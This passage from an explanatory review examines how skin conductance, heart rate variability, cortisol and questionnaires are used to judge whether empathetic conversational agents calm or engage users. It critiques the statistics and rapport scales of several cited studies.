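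Lost data can also bias a comparison. People move more in lively conversations, so sensors may fail most often when arousal is high. If an empathetic agent produces livelier conversations, researchers may discard more data from its users' most aroused moments and wrongly conclude that it calmed them. They should report how much data they removed or corrected for each agent. *Guidelines for Reporting Articles on Psychiatry and Heart rate variability (GRAPH)* (Quintana, Alvares and Heathers, 2016) provides a reporting checklist. *Heart Rate Variability and Cardiac Vagal Tone in Psychophysiological Research* (Laborde, Mosley and Thayer, 2017) cautions that heart rate variability data are easy to collect but difficult to interpret.

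### From a rise in the signal to an emotion

Even with a perfect recording, a rise in skin conductance isn't enough to show that someone is stressed, though experiments may show that stress raises it. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary analysed this mistaken inference in 1990. To infer stress from a rise, a researcher also has to know how common stress is and how often skin conductance rises without it.

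Suppose that a user is stressed in 30% of moments during a conversation. Her skin conductance rises in 80% of the stressed moments and in 40% of the others, perhaps because she laughs, moves or thinks hard. These invented rates give the following numbers for 100 moments:

| | Signal rises | Signal does not rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stressed** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **Not stressed** | 28 | 42 | 70 |
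| **Total** | 52 | 48 | 100 |

When the signal rises, the probability of stress is:

0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

A rise in the signal increases the probability of stress from 30% to 46%, and the absence of a rise lowers it to 12.5%. But an agent that treated every rise as stress would be wrong about more than half of them. If stress occurred in only 10% of moments, just 18% of rises would coincide with stress, so a method that works during a stressful laboratory task may fail in everyday conversation if stress is less common there.

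More sensitive equipment would help less than reducing the number of rises that occur without stress. Gaspar and Esteves (2022), in *Empathy development from adolescence to adulthood and its consistency across targets*, argue that a skin conductance response doesn't prove an empathic response, but that every empathic response involves one. The second claim is probably too strong, since some healthy people show few skin conductance responses to anything. Even if the same were true of stress, and every stressed moment produced a rise, the probability of stress given a rise would increase only from 46% to 52%. If researchers instead reduced the rate of rises in other moments from 40% to 10%, by controlling movement, effort and temperature, the probability would reach 77%.

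### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

Combining several signals would solve much of this problem if each emotion produced its own pattern. Anger and fear, for example, might both raise heart rate and skin conductance, but in different proportions. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this idea the fingerprints hypothesis. The hypothesis allows instances of anger to vary somewhat, just as a person's fingerprints vary with pressure and sweat but can still identify them.

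*Emotion fingerprints or emotion populations?* (Siegel et al., 2018) tested whether each emotion category has its own bodily pattern by combining 202 studies that induced emotions in the laboratory and measured the autonomic nervous system's response. It found no one-to-one match between emotion categories and bodily patterns. This result fits the theory of constructed emotion, in which a category such as anger covers varied instances that need not share a bodily pattern. Someone who shouts at a driver and someone who silently resents a manager may both be angry, but shouting and staying silent place different physical demands on the body.

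Barrett stresses in *Variation is the norm* that this variation isn't random. Bodily responses may depend on the situation and on what the person is preparing to do. An agent that knew the situation might therefore learn more from the signals than one that looked for a universal pattern of anger.

*Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (Kreibig, 2010), a review of 134 publications, gave more support to the idea of distinct patterns. It found considerable specificity when emotions were divided into subtypes. Tearful sadness, for instance, might produce a different response from quiet, withdrawn sadness. Narrow subtypes could have fairly regular patterns even if the broad category has none, so the two reviews conflict less than they first appear to. But this helps an agent only if it can tell which subtype the user is feeling, and it may need to understand the conversation first to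 do that.

The dispute over discrete emotions is old. *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2013) responds to a 2011 meta-analysis by Lench, Flores and Bench that claimed support for them. Pooling past studies may not settle the dispute, because pooling averages over people and situations, and film clips in a laboratory seldom provoke very intense emotions.

Newer methods have produced some evidence for patterns of bodily response linked to emotions. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* describes an experiment in which healthy older adults watched five emotional clips. The researchers looked for recurring bodily states without using information about which clip was playing, and some states appeared more often during certain clips. But everyone watched the clips in the same order, so the researchers couldn't rule out fatigue or other order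 effects.

Machine learning results need similar caution. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* explains that researchers usually choose the emotion categories first, then select clips or music that separate them as clearly as possible. A program that learns to tell apart people's recorded responses may have learned the differences between a chase scene and a funeral scene rather than between fear and sadness. It might do much worse at recognizing a user's fear of an exam.

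### How well the body agrees with what people report

Bodily signals can match ratings fairly well in controlled experiments. Kriklenko and colleagues cite research in which heart rate variability, recorded while people listened to standard emotional sounds, distinguished levels of valence and arousal with about 84% accuracy. The match is much weaker in conversations. In Saffaryazdi and colleagues' experiment with a digital human, for example, skin conductance and pulse matched users' arousal ratings only modestly better than guessing would.

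In *Are You Really Empathic?*, Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) studied live conversations between people in which one participant described a personal experience, usually an unpleasant one, while others listened and responded naturally. The listeners wore wrist sensors and afterwards rated how much empathy they had felt. Neither heart rate nor skin conductance reliably distinguished listeners who reported more empathy from those who reported less. With only 18 people, who formed 34 speaker–listener pairs, the study could have missed a modest difference. It also measured empathy rather than stress, and a person can feel strong concern while staying calm.

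Hasan and colleagues found more variable signals in listeners who described themselves as generally empathetic. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers first standardised each person's data by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If they did this separately for each conversation, every recording would have a standard deviation of 1, so none could be more variable than another. If they standardised across several conversations, one person's sessions could still differ in variability, but most of the difference between people would disappear.

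Weak agreement doesn't always mean that the body and the feeling are unrelated. Ratings and sensors both contain errors, and these errors lower the correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rating × reliability of signal)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no random error. If two measures have a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, their observed correlation will be about 0.39. The measures can also differ because a single rating may reflect the most upsetting minute of a ten-minute conversation, whereas an average of the sensor data weights every minute equally. More frequent ratings would be easier to compare with the sensor data but would interrupt the conversation.

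These limits matter most when a watch or an agent tries to judge one person's emotion at one moment. Comparing groups is less demanding, because random errors partly average out. Suppose that an empathetic agent reduces the share of stressed moments from 30% to 20% and changes nothing else. With the same invented rates as before, skin conductance would rise in 48% of moments instead of 52%:

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.48

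A large enough experiment could detect this difference. But the same drop to 48% would occur if stress stayed at 30% and users moved less, making rises in unstressed moments less common (about 34% instead of 40%). To attribute the drop to calmer emotions, researchers would need to show that the two groups spoke, moved and concentrated to a similar extent.

Under those conditions, skin conductance can help show whether an agent changed arousal and roughly when. It can also confirm that a stressful task aroused people before the agent tried to comfort them. Heart rate and its variability can add information if researchers also record breathing and posture. But lower arousal could mean that a user felt either soothed or bored, so researchers still have to ask users how they felt.

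## Physiological experiments with empathetic agents

In *Effects of AI Conversational Agents on Stress Reduction*, Von Ahlefeldt, Margondai and colleagues reviewed 34 trials from 2015 to 2025 in which adults used a chatbot to manage stress. Most relied on questionnaires, and few recorded a bodily signal such as heart rate variability. About half found that stress fell significantly more among chatbot users than among controls, but these results don't show whether the users' bodies were calmer too.

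The experiments that recorded bodily signals are mostly small, and only some of them compare an empathetic agent with a neutral one. Researchers also disagree about which bodily changes would count as an improvement.

### An apology and a job interview

In 2003, Mori, Prendinger and Ishizuka had people play a quiz with an animated character and deliberately delayed the game. Players' skin conductance was lower when the character apologised for the delay than when it ignored the problem. Datar, Ferland and colleagues cite this experiment in *Measuring Physiological Markers of Stress During Conversational Agent Interactions* as a sign that an agent's empathy may offset frustration caused by the interface.

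The apology may have helped by giving players information rather than sympathy. During an unexplained delay, players may wonder whether they pressed the wrong key, and they learn from an apology that the computer is at fault. A neutral message such as "The program is still loading" might have calmed them just as well. The character was also making amends for its own failure, which is different from comforting someone about a bad day at work.

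Prendinger and Ishizuka tested a companion that gave empathetic feedback during a job interview. Five people received the feedback and five did not. Over the whole interview, the feedback made no clear difference. Skin conductance was lower with the feedback while the interviewer was asking questions, but the heart rate results contradicted the researchers' prediction.

Prendinger and Ishizuka reported the skin conductance result as t(10). A t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its uncertainty. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information used to estimate that uncertainty. Comparing two groups of five people gives 8 degrees of freedom (10 − 2), so that comparison can't have produced the reported 10.

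Unless the reported 10 degrees of freedom is a misprint, the test probably counted the interview's ten questions rather than people. Comparing the two groups' averages question by question gives 9 degrees of freedom. Treating all twenty averages as separate values gives 18, or anything from 9 to 18 with a common correction for unequal variance. Of these calculations, only the corrected one can produce 10.

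Treating each question, rather than each person, as a data point can make one unusual person look like strong evidence. Suppose all five people with the companion's feedback have skin conductance 20% above their resting level. Four of the five without it are also at 20%, but the fifth is nervous and stays at 70%. The group averages are then 20% and 30%. The nervous person raises the second group's average on every question. If the averages vary by only about 3 percentage points from question to question, comparing them across questions gives a t of about 7.5, which looks like overwhelming evidence. Comparing the ten people instead gives a t of 1, which is no evidence of a difference.

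### Stronger rapport and larger skin responses

Saffaryazdi and colleagues ran a larger experiment with the digital human that mirrored emotions detected from brain activity, skin conductance and pulse. Twenty-three university students and staff talked to this version and to a neutral one with the same face and voice. The neutral version showed no expression while participants spoke and gave neutral replies. Participants described how each of eight pictures made them feel and talked about related experiences. There were two pictures for each combination of high or low arousal and pleasant or unpleasant valence.

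Participants rated the mirroring version as more empathetic and better at identifying their feelings, especially when those feelings were pleasant or highly aroused. Of the participants, 82% reported more rapport with it (a sense of mutual attention, warmth and coordination), and 86% liked it more. The two versions did not differ significantly in the overall quality of the interaction or in how much the agent seemed like a real person.

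The percentages fit 22 people (18 and 19 of them) better than 23, so one person's answers may be missing. The tests of rapport and liking have 42 residual degrees of freedom, as if the 44 questionnaires came from 44 different people (44 − 2). A test that accounted for each person meeting both agents would have 21. If this was a mistake, it probably weakened the result, because some people rate everything highly, and comparing each person's ratings of the two agents would have removed that source of noise. If people were equally likely to favour either agent, 18 or more out of 22 would favour the mirroring one in only about one in 460 experiments.

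This is fairly strong evidence that participants preferred the mirroring agent. But because they interacted with both versions, they could easily guess which one the researchers hoped they would prefer.

With the mirroring agent, people also had larger, faster-rising skin conductance peaks and higher heart rate variability. Brain activity did not differ significantly, perhaps because talking made the recordings noisy. Saffaryazdi and colleagues conclude that the mirroring agent was more engaging and that people regulated their emotions better with it.

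The physiological evidence is less extensive than it looks in the tables of results, because many of the measures are nearly the same. The tables list six significant measures of skin conductance and thirteen of the heartbeat, out of fourteen heartbeat measures tested. The thirteen heartbeat results are closer to one or two separate findings. Skin conductance has the same problem. For example, the variance of its peaks is the square of their standard deviation. The analysis used ranks, and squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so both measures have the same test result (F = 9.12). Among the heartbeat measures, RMSSD, which measures beat-to-beat variation, has almost the same result as another measure based on the same successive differences (F = 9.98 and 9.92).

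The tests of bodily signals also appear to count conversations rather than people. They have 111 residual degrees of freedom for skin conductance and 103 for the heartbeat, whereas comparing 23 people's averages for the two agents would give 22. This is more worrying here than counting questionnaires was for rapport. If two or three people reacted strongly to the mirroring agent in every conversation, each of those conversations could count as independent evidence. Averaging each person's recordings for each agent before comparing the agents would avoid this.

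The degrees of freedom also suggest that many recordings are missing. If all 23 people discussed all eight pictures, there were 184 conversations. The skin conductance test is consistent with 113 to 135 recordings, depending on how the analysis handled differences between people, so at least a quarter seem to be missing. This could bias the comparison if sensors failed more often in lively conversations.

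### Listening, speaking and a slower heart

The average time between heartbeats was also longer with the mirroring agent, which means that people's hearts beat more slowly. Simple excitement would explain the larger skin conductance peaks, but it usually speeds up the heart, so it may not explain both results.

Close attention could explain both results, since it can slow the heart for a few seconds while the skin responds to something significant. Differences in speaking time could also explain the heart results, even if emotions did not differ. The mirroring agent both asked questions and told participants how it felt about each picture, so they may have spent more time listening. The researchers did not record breathing, which speech disrupts, but they did record audio and left it for later research. Measuring how long each person spoke to each agent would be a simple way to test this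 explanation.

Speaking to an agent doesn't have to raise average heart rate. In a study by Datar and colleagues, 21 students wearing wristbands gave a stressful job-interview speech, then talked for about nine minutes to a voice assistant that a person was secretly operating. Among the ten students who had also rested beforehand, average heart rate was 4.06 beats per minute higher than at rest during the speech, but 1.16 lower than at rest during the conversation. The assistant mostly asked about their schedules and whether they expected anything stressful. The conversation always came after the speech, so relief that the speech was over may have lowered heart rate.

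Datar and colleagues also point out that heart rate at rest and heart rate during the conversation had a correlation of 0.97. This shows that people with higher resting heart rates also had higher heart rates while talking. It doesn't show that the conversation was relaxing, because the correlation would have been just as high if the conversation had raised everyone's heart rate by 20 beats per minute.

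They compared each person's highest skin conductance during the rest period with the highest during the conversation, and called the average difference of 1.82 microsiemens small. But the average response to the stressful speech, which they may have calculated differently, was only 0.32 microsiemens. A nine-minute conversation is also more likely to include a high reading than a five-minute rest. Heart rate is therefore better evidence than skin conductance that the assistant caused no stress.

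Nervousness may also have contributed to the larger skin conductance peaks in Saffaryazdi and colleagues' experiment, as the researchers acknowledge. Some participants said afterwards that the mirroring agent made them nervous. One called it "realistic but weird", and another expected strangers and machines to react neutrally. The agent's frequent errors about valence may have added to the unease.

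Participants rated their valence and arousal after every conversation, which could have helped to distinguish pleasant engagement from unease. However, the paper reports only that these ratings matched the topics and the agent's detections to some extent. It does not report whether people felt better, or more aroused, with one agent than with the other. Its claim that they felt stronger emotions with the mirroring agent therefore rests mainly on physiological measurements.

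### When a rise is success and when a fall is

Mori, Prendinger and Ishizuka treated lower skin conductance as a success because they took it to mean less frustration, while Saffaryazdi and colleagues treated larger skin conductance responses as a success because they took them to mean more engagement. Both interpretations can make sense, since a person waiting for a slow computer might benefit from calming down and a person describing a holiday might enjoy becoming excited. But almost any change can count as a benefit if researchers choose the interpretation after seeing the data.

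Nishimura and colleagues aimed for a rise because they wanted to make watching football on television more exciting. Twenty-four people in their twenties watched short clips of Japan's matches either alone, with four small robots that spoke in a flat voice, or with four robots that became livelier when the match did. The robots read out fans' comments from social media, and the lively ones varied their volume, pitch and pauses between remarks according to how many comments fans were posting.

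The robots raised viewers' arousal, as measured by both ratings and bodily signals, and viewers were more motivated to interact with them again. Because the researchers had predicted this direction and asked viewers how they felt, the result is easier to interpret than a rise in skin conductance alone. However, the lively robots matched the mood of other fans without detecting the viewer's own emotion. That mood usually suited someone watching the same goal. Louder and more frequent speech can also raise skin conductance without creating a sense of shared excitement.

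Saffaryazdi and colleagues could have made a separate prediction for each type of picture. A helpful agent should probably lower arousal for unpleasant, highly arousing pictures, but might raise it for pleasant ones. Averaging all the pictures can hide both effects. If an agent raised arousal by 2 points for pleasant pictures and lowered it by 2 for unpleasant ones, the average change would be zero even though the agent worked as intended. An overall rise could also come from an agent that made frightened people more frightened.

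### Catching a feeling or reading a signal

An agent's displayed emotion can affect someone in at least two ways. It may evoke a feeling through contagion, or it may give information, as when an angry face signals that the agent won't tolerate being cheated. Choi, de Melo and colleagues (2014), in *Physiological evidence for a dual process model of the social effects*, tried to separate these routes by measuring people's physiological responses while they played games of trust against animated faces.

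The researchers first showed participants 36 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. They divided participants into a highly sensitive and a less sensitive group based on skin conductance during the pictures. They expected the first group to catch the agents' feelings and the second to treat those feelings as information.

In a pilot experiment with 79 people, both groups tended to cooperate more with an agent that smiled after mutual cooperation than with one that smiled after exploiting them, but the overall effect of expression was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). The pilot also showed a problem with using heart rate to measure valence. Heart rate slowed more for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones in highly sensitive people, but showed no such difference in less sensitive people, who made up about half the sample.

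In the main experiment, participants played 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with each of three agents. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the exploited player earned 3. A "strong" agent showed anger when the participant exploited it and sadness when both defected. A "soft" agent showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. A "cooperative" agent showed all four emotions. All three agents defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move.

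If people catch an agent's feelings, they should cooperate most with the soft agent, which often spreads joy. If they treat its feelings as information, they may exploit it, because its regret suggests that it feels indebted to them. The two groups' average cooperation rates fitted these different predictions:

| Participants | Strong agent | Soft agent | Cooperative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highly sensitive** | 24% | 38% | 32% |
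| **Less sensitive** | 41% | 31% | 52% |

Highly sensitive participants also had higher skin conductance and greater heart-rate slowing when an agent they had exploited looked angry than when it looked neutral. They rated the soft agent as friendlier and more sympathetic than the strong one, while less sensitive participants showed no clear preference in their ratings. Choi and colleagues conclude that displayed emotion affects some people mainly through feeling and others mainly through inference.

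Sensitivity was a preexisting trait, so other differences that accompany it may explain the pattern. Highly sensitive people might also have been more attentive, more anxious or less experienced with strategic games. A stronger test would separate the information people get from the expressions from the feelings they catch. For example, researchers could tell participants that a random program chose the expressions. Participants would then have no reason to use the expressions as information, but they might still catch the feelings.

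Problems in the reporting also make it hard to judge how reliable the result is, though they don't necessarily overturn it. The researchers recruited 50 people and removed some data because of recording errors. The table of cooperation rates covers 36 people, but the degrees of freedom in the main tests fit all 50. The standard deviations in that table are about 0.05, compared with 0.3 in the pilot, and look more like standard errors.

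The experiment suggests that an empathetic agent's comforting expression could affect users in different ways. One person might feel soothed by the agent's concern, while another might conclude that the agent is on her side and expect useful help. The expression would have to change the first person's arousal to work, but not the second's. However, the agents in the game showed feelings about winning and losing points, not about a participant's troubles, so the results may not apply to comforting expressions.

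### Bad news from a supposed AI physician

Skin and heart signals can change within seconds, while cortisol, a stress hormone, changes over minutes and so suits longer encounters. *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (Mayer, Swysen and colleagues, 2026) measured cortisol in 163 healthy people during a simulated genetic consultation. A physician first told them that they had a one-in-three chance of Huntington's disease, a severe inherited brain disorder, and later that their test was positive. Participants knew that the diagnosis was not real.

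Each participant met either a human physician, in person or by video call, or a supposed AI physician, presented as a chatbot or a talking avatar. Members of the research team secretly operated both AI versions, using the same script as the human physicians. The experiment took place in 2022, before advanced chatbots were widely used.

| Physician | Stress rating | Credibility of the situation | Memory, multiple-choice questions | Visual memory |
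|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, in person | 63.3 | 47.9 | 93% | 75% |
| Human, video call | 63.7 | 45.3 | 96% | 92% |
| Supposed AI, chatbot | 51.1 | 45.0 | 86% | 64% |
| Supposed AI, avatar | 53.0 | 31.9 | 94% | 85% |

Mayer and colleagues had predicted more stress with the AI physicians but found less. Average stress ratings were 63.5 for the two human formats together and 52.1 for the two AI formats (d = 0.46). Neither human format differed significantly from either AI format on its own, so the evidence comes from the combined comparison.

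Cortisol in saliva partly supported the ratings. It fell over the session in every group, which suggests that people arrived tense and then relaxed, even though they were hearing bad news. Average levels did not differ between groups, but cortisol fell faster with the supposed AI (p = 0.009). If the researchers used natural logarithms and counted time in samples, cortisol fell about 8% between consecutive samples with a human physician and 11% with a supposed AI. This difference remained after adjusting for factors such as age, smoking and caffeine. Taken separately, the difference between the avatar and the in-person physician was weaker and was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment (p = 0.107).

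The researchers suggest that people may feel less judged by a machine. That is plausible, but the formats differed in much more than whether users thought the physician was human. The chatbot's users read and typed, the avatar's users saw an artificial face, and those with a human physician saw a real person react to them. A cleaner test would give everyone the same chatbot and tell half of them that a human physician was writing.

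People may also have been less stressed because they took the AI consultation less seriously. On average, they rated the situation's credibility at 38.3 with the supposed AI and 46.7 with a human. That difference was not statistically significant, but people who found the situation more credible also reported more stress. In the in-person group, each extra point of credibility was associated with about half a point more stress. At that rate, the 8.4-point difference in credibility would account for about 4 points of the 11-point difference in stress. This estimate is rough because the link was weaker for the avatar.

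The memory results are another reason not to treat lower stress as a benefit in itself. Chatbot users remembered less than people who had a video call, both on multiple-choice questions and about what they had seen. A patient who leaves calm but has missed part of the diagnosis may be worse off. But the avatar's users remembered about as much as people who met a human, so lower stress doesn't have to come with poorer memory.

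The experiment by Mayer and colleagues shows how people respond to bad news from something they believe is an AI. Because it did not vary empathy, it does not show whether kinder wording would have lowered their stress further.

### When people feel better and their bodies work harder

In some experiments, bodily signals and reported feelings seem to move in opposite directions. *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting* (Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, describes a randomised experiment in which 297 people talked to a person, talked to a chatbot or did a control activity. Talking to a person reduced loneliness and increased connection more than talking to a chatbot did. But both kinds of conversation lowered heart rate variability, which the researchers interpret as a sign that connecting with someone is stressful for the body in the short term.

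On that view, a conversation can be good for someone without being relaxing, as exercise can. The view also challenges the assumption that an agent has failed if heart rate variability falls. However, speech, breathing and mental effort could all lower heart rate variability without any emotional harm. The abstract gives no effect sizes and does not describe the control activity or specify whether people spoke or typed, so it is little help in choosing between these explanations.

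The result is compatible with Saffaryazdi and colleagues' finding of higher heart rate variability with a mirroring agent. Proctor and colleagues compared conversations with a control activity, whereas Saffaryazdi and colleagues compared two conversations. Talking might lower variability in general, and a mirroring agent might lower it less than a neutral one. Testing this would require an experiment with both agents and a silent control.

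*Moods, Bots, and Bodies* describes a smaller comparison in which 30 students wore sensors while brainstorming for an essay for 25 minutes with either a human teacher or a chatbot. Overall mood improved in both groups, but positive mood rose more with the teacher. Students who used the chatbot reported more stress and discouragement and had higher cumulative cardiovascular activation, although the groups' signals did not differ in how they changed over time.

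Those two bodily findings can be reconciled, because cumulative activation is the area under the curve, which depends on a person's level as well as on how it changes. A student whose heart beats steadily at 80 beats per minute has 2,000 heartbeats in 25 minutes, while one at a steady 70 has 1,750, even though neither has reacted to anything. If the chatbot group's total was higher but its curve had the same shape, its members may have had faster hearts from the start, which could easily happen by chance with so few people. Subtracting each student's resting level first would remove this problem.

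*What our body's response reveals about AI in the classroom* (Nanyang Technological University, 2025), by three of the researchers, describes the students' experiences in more detail. Several preferred the chatbot because they felt less judged, which fits Mayer and colleagues' explanation for the lower stress with a supposed AI physician. A month later, however, students who had worked with the teacher could recall specific advice, encouragement or a personal story, whereas most chatbot users struggled to recall anything from the session.

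The essay outlines were of similar average quality in both groups, but quality varied more among chatbot users. One teacher appears to have worked with all 15 students in the human group, so her warmth or skill could explain much of the difference in mood. The study did not compare the chatbot with a more empathetic version, so some of the discouragement may have come from its probing questions about students' ideas rather than from a lack of sympathy.

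In everyday use, bodily signals can also suggest a benefit that the chatbot didn't cause. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a field study of a stress-management chatbot that used data from wearable devices. For the 30 people who used it, average heart rate was 76.4 beats per minute during conversations, compared with 80.7 in the hour before and 80.4 in the hour after. People may have sat down to use the chatbot and got up afterwards, which would produce the same dip without any emotional change. Heart rate was also recorded during conversations in only 107 sessions, compared with 290 before and after, so the averages partly come from different occasions.

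Daily heart rate also declined slightly over the study, but time accounted for less than half a percent of the variation (r = −0.068). Reported feelings improved about as much with a comparison chatbot, perhaps because both chatbots guided users through reflection and taught coping skills. The researchers do not credit the chatbot with either the improvement in feelings or the lower heart rate. Comparing the conversations with other times when the same people sat quietly, such as while reading, would show whether rest explains the whole dip.

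## Measuring rapport, liking and engagement

Participants in Saffaryazdi and colleagues' experiment reported greater rapport with the mirroring agent and liked it more. Many studies of empathetic agents measure success by rapport, liking or engagement, and some treat the three as almost interchangeable. Liking is a user's attitude towards the agent, rapport is a quality of their conversation, and engagement is how much the user uses the agent or becomes absorbed in it. A user might like an agent but have little rapport with it because it keeps interrupting, or might spend an hour with an agent despite finding it annoying.

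### What rapport consists of

*The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides rapport into mutual attention (people concentrate on each other), positivity (they feel friendly towards each other) and coordination (they respond to each other smoothly).

These parts usually occur together, but not always. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal give the example of teenage boys in a verbal fight, who pay close attention to each other without any warmth. Friends competing to tell a newcomer a funny story are warm but badly coordinated. Pedestrians on a busy crossing coordinate their movements while taking hardly any interest in each other.

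Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also proposed that the parts of rapport change in importance as people get to know each other. Strangers expect some awkwardness, so early rapport depends mostly on attention and positivity. People who know each other well expect their conversations to run smoothly and don't need to be as polite, so coordination matters more and positivity less. If this is right, rapport should be hardest to tell apart from liking in a first conversation, which is when most experiments with agents measure it.

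Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal note that a person who only pretends to be interested and friendly can still produce a feeling of rapport in someone else. An agent that feels no interest or warmth might therefore also create rapport. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal expected coordination to be harder to fake because it depends on taking the other person's perspective.

### A listener that nods at the right moment

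In *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*, Gratch, Wang and colleagues (2007) tested whether a program could create rapport without understanding what people said. Participants watched clips from a training video about sexual harassment and retold the story to a listener. Some spoke to a person face to face, and the others to an animated character that the researchers said was showing a human listener's movements.

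That was true of only one version of the character, which copied a real listener's head movements and posture. In another version, a program made the character nod in response to changes in the speaker's voice and copy her nods and shifts in posture, but the program did not use the meaning of her words. The last version replayed movements that the program had produced for an earlier speaker, so the character nodded about as often but at the wrong moments.

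| Listener | Rapport (0–8) | Likeable (0–7) | Trustworthy (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, face to face | 5.53 | 4.63 | 4.89 |
| Character with well-timed nods | 5.04 | 4.15 | 3.65 |
| Character with mistimed nods | 4.79 | 4.67 | 4.56 |
| Character copying a real listener | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.40 |

Gratch and colleagues conclude that the character with well-timed nods was as good as a person at creating rapport, because its rapport score was not significantly lower. But the experiment had only 20 to 24 speakers per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The same character scored significantly lower than a person for trustworthiness, so how well it compared with a person depended on what was measured.

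Better timing barely changed rapport ratings (5.04 compared with 4.79), but how people spoke gave evidence that timing matters. Gratch and colleagues compared 12 pairs of speakers. Both speakers in a pair saw the same sequence of movements, but it was well timed for one and mistimed for the other. Speakers who saw mistimed nods used fillers such as "um" about twice as often (15.8 times compared with 8.0).

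But the 12 speakers in this comparison who saw well-timed nods were unusually fluent. All 24 speakers in their group used 13.1 fillers on average, so the other 12 must have averaged about 18:

2 × 13.1 − 8.0 = 18.2

That is more than the average of 14.0 for everyone who saw mistimed nods, so the apparent benefit of good timing depended heavily on which speakers the researchers included.

Story length is even harder to interpret, because someone may keep talking if the listener seems fascinated or if badly timed nods make her doubt that the listener has followed the story. In a companion experiment, *Can virtual humans be more engaging than real ones?* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007), people described a cartoon for 190 seconds to a responsive character and for 102 seconds to a person. The researchers took the longer stories as a sign of engagement, although reported rapport did not differ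 and they had not assigned people to groups at random. In the experiment with the training video, by contrast, people in the 12 pairs said more to the character with mistimed nods (459 words compared with 299), and the researchers took this as evidence that good timing matters.

### Turning a relationship into a score

The rapport scale in the training-video experiment had ten statements, including "I felt I had a connection with the listener." For liking, participants rated how likeable the listener was. Questions about social presence typically ask whether talking to the agent felt like talking to a real person, and those about interaction quality whether the conversation was smooth or pleasant. The Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire from psychotherapy, asks about the bond between client and therapist and whether they agree on goals and how to reach them. A user could agree with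 an exercise coach about goals without feeling close to it.

Researchers can put similar questions under different labels. In *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience*, Kurata, Saeki and colleagues (2025) wrote questionnaires for people practising English with a human tutor or an animated agent. Their rapport scale includes a question about having "a good conversation", which another researcher might count as interaction quality. Their engagement scale includes "favorable feelings" towards the partner, which is liking. A more likeable agent would therefore score higher on engagement even if users paid no more attention to the task.

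In SENSE-7, Suh and colleagues' scheme for perceived empathy, users rate one statement for each of seven dimensions. The statements cover whether the agent understood the user's feelings and point of view, responded appropriately and supportively, showed curiosity, considered the user's circumstances and remembered what the user had told it. Suh and colleagues collected ratings from 109 employees of a large technology company, who had 695 conversations with chatbots about real tasks and problems.

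Employees randomly assigned to a version of GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic rated its empathy about 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale than those assigned to GPT-4 without the instructions. This design made a difference easier to find, though, because the researchers based the instructions on the same seven dimensions as the ratings.

### Why a reliable scale may not measure rapport

Researchers usually report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer its items. If all the items vary equally, the formula is:

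α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. The ten-item rapport scale in the training-video experiment had an alpha of 0.89, which implies an average correlation of about 0.45. Many researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable alpha. Badly worded questions can produce a low alpha. In Kurata and colleagues' study, the three questions about concentration had an alpha of only 0.24 for role-play with human tutors, perhaps because some students didn't notice that one question asked about being distracted, so a high answer to it meant poor concentration.

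A high alpha doesn't prove that a scale measures only one thing. Suppose five rapport items correlate at 0.6 with each other, and so do five liking items, but each rapport item correlates at only 0.1 with each liking item. Each set of five has an alpha of 0.88. If a researcher combines all ten into one "rapport" scale, alpha is still 0.83, although the scale mixes two nearly unrelated things.

Two reliable scales may also measure almost the same thing. If the correlation between rapport items and liking items is 0.55 instead of 0.1, each five-item scale still has an alpha of 0.88, but the total scores correlate at 0.81, or about 0.92 after correcting for random error. A researcher who found that an agent increased both rapport and liking would then have little more than one finding.

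SENSE-7's seven ratings had an alpha of 0.94, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they may reflect a single underlying judgement. The dimensions do sometimes differ. When employees rated individual replies on all seven, 8.4% of the replies were poor on one dimension and good on another. But ratings of whole conversations may largely reflect how satisfied people were. Overall empathy correlated with success at the task (0.62) and with wanting to use the agent again (0.60), so people may have judged a chatbot as more empathetic partly because it solved their problem.

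Factor analysis examines which answers rise and fall together. Kurata and colleagues tested whether nine rapport questions reflect three separate qualities or one. For role-play with the agent, the three-part and one-part models fitted almost equally well (0.984 and 0.981 on an index where 1 is best). For discussions with the agent, the three-part model fitted somewhat better. Research on robots suggests two parts instead. According to *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026), questions about attention and coordination form one group in such data and questions about warmth form another. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), these two parts of the same scale had alphas of 0.84 and 0.90.

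Researchers can also compare a scale with other questionnaires. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) explains that a scale's scores should correlate with measures of closely related concepts but not with measures of unrelated ones. This check is less decisive for rapport and liking because warmth is part of rapport, so some correlation is expected. An experiment could separate the two more clearly. Delaying an agent's replies should reduce coordination more than liking, while giving it a more attractive face should increase liking more than coordination. If the rapport and liking scores moved together in both cases, researchers would have little reason to report them separately.

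### What behaviour adds

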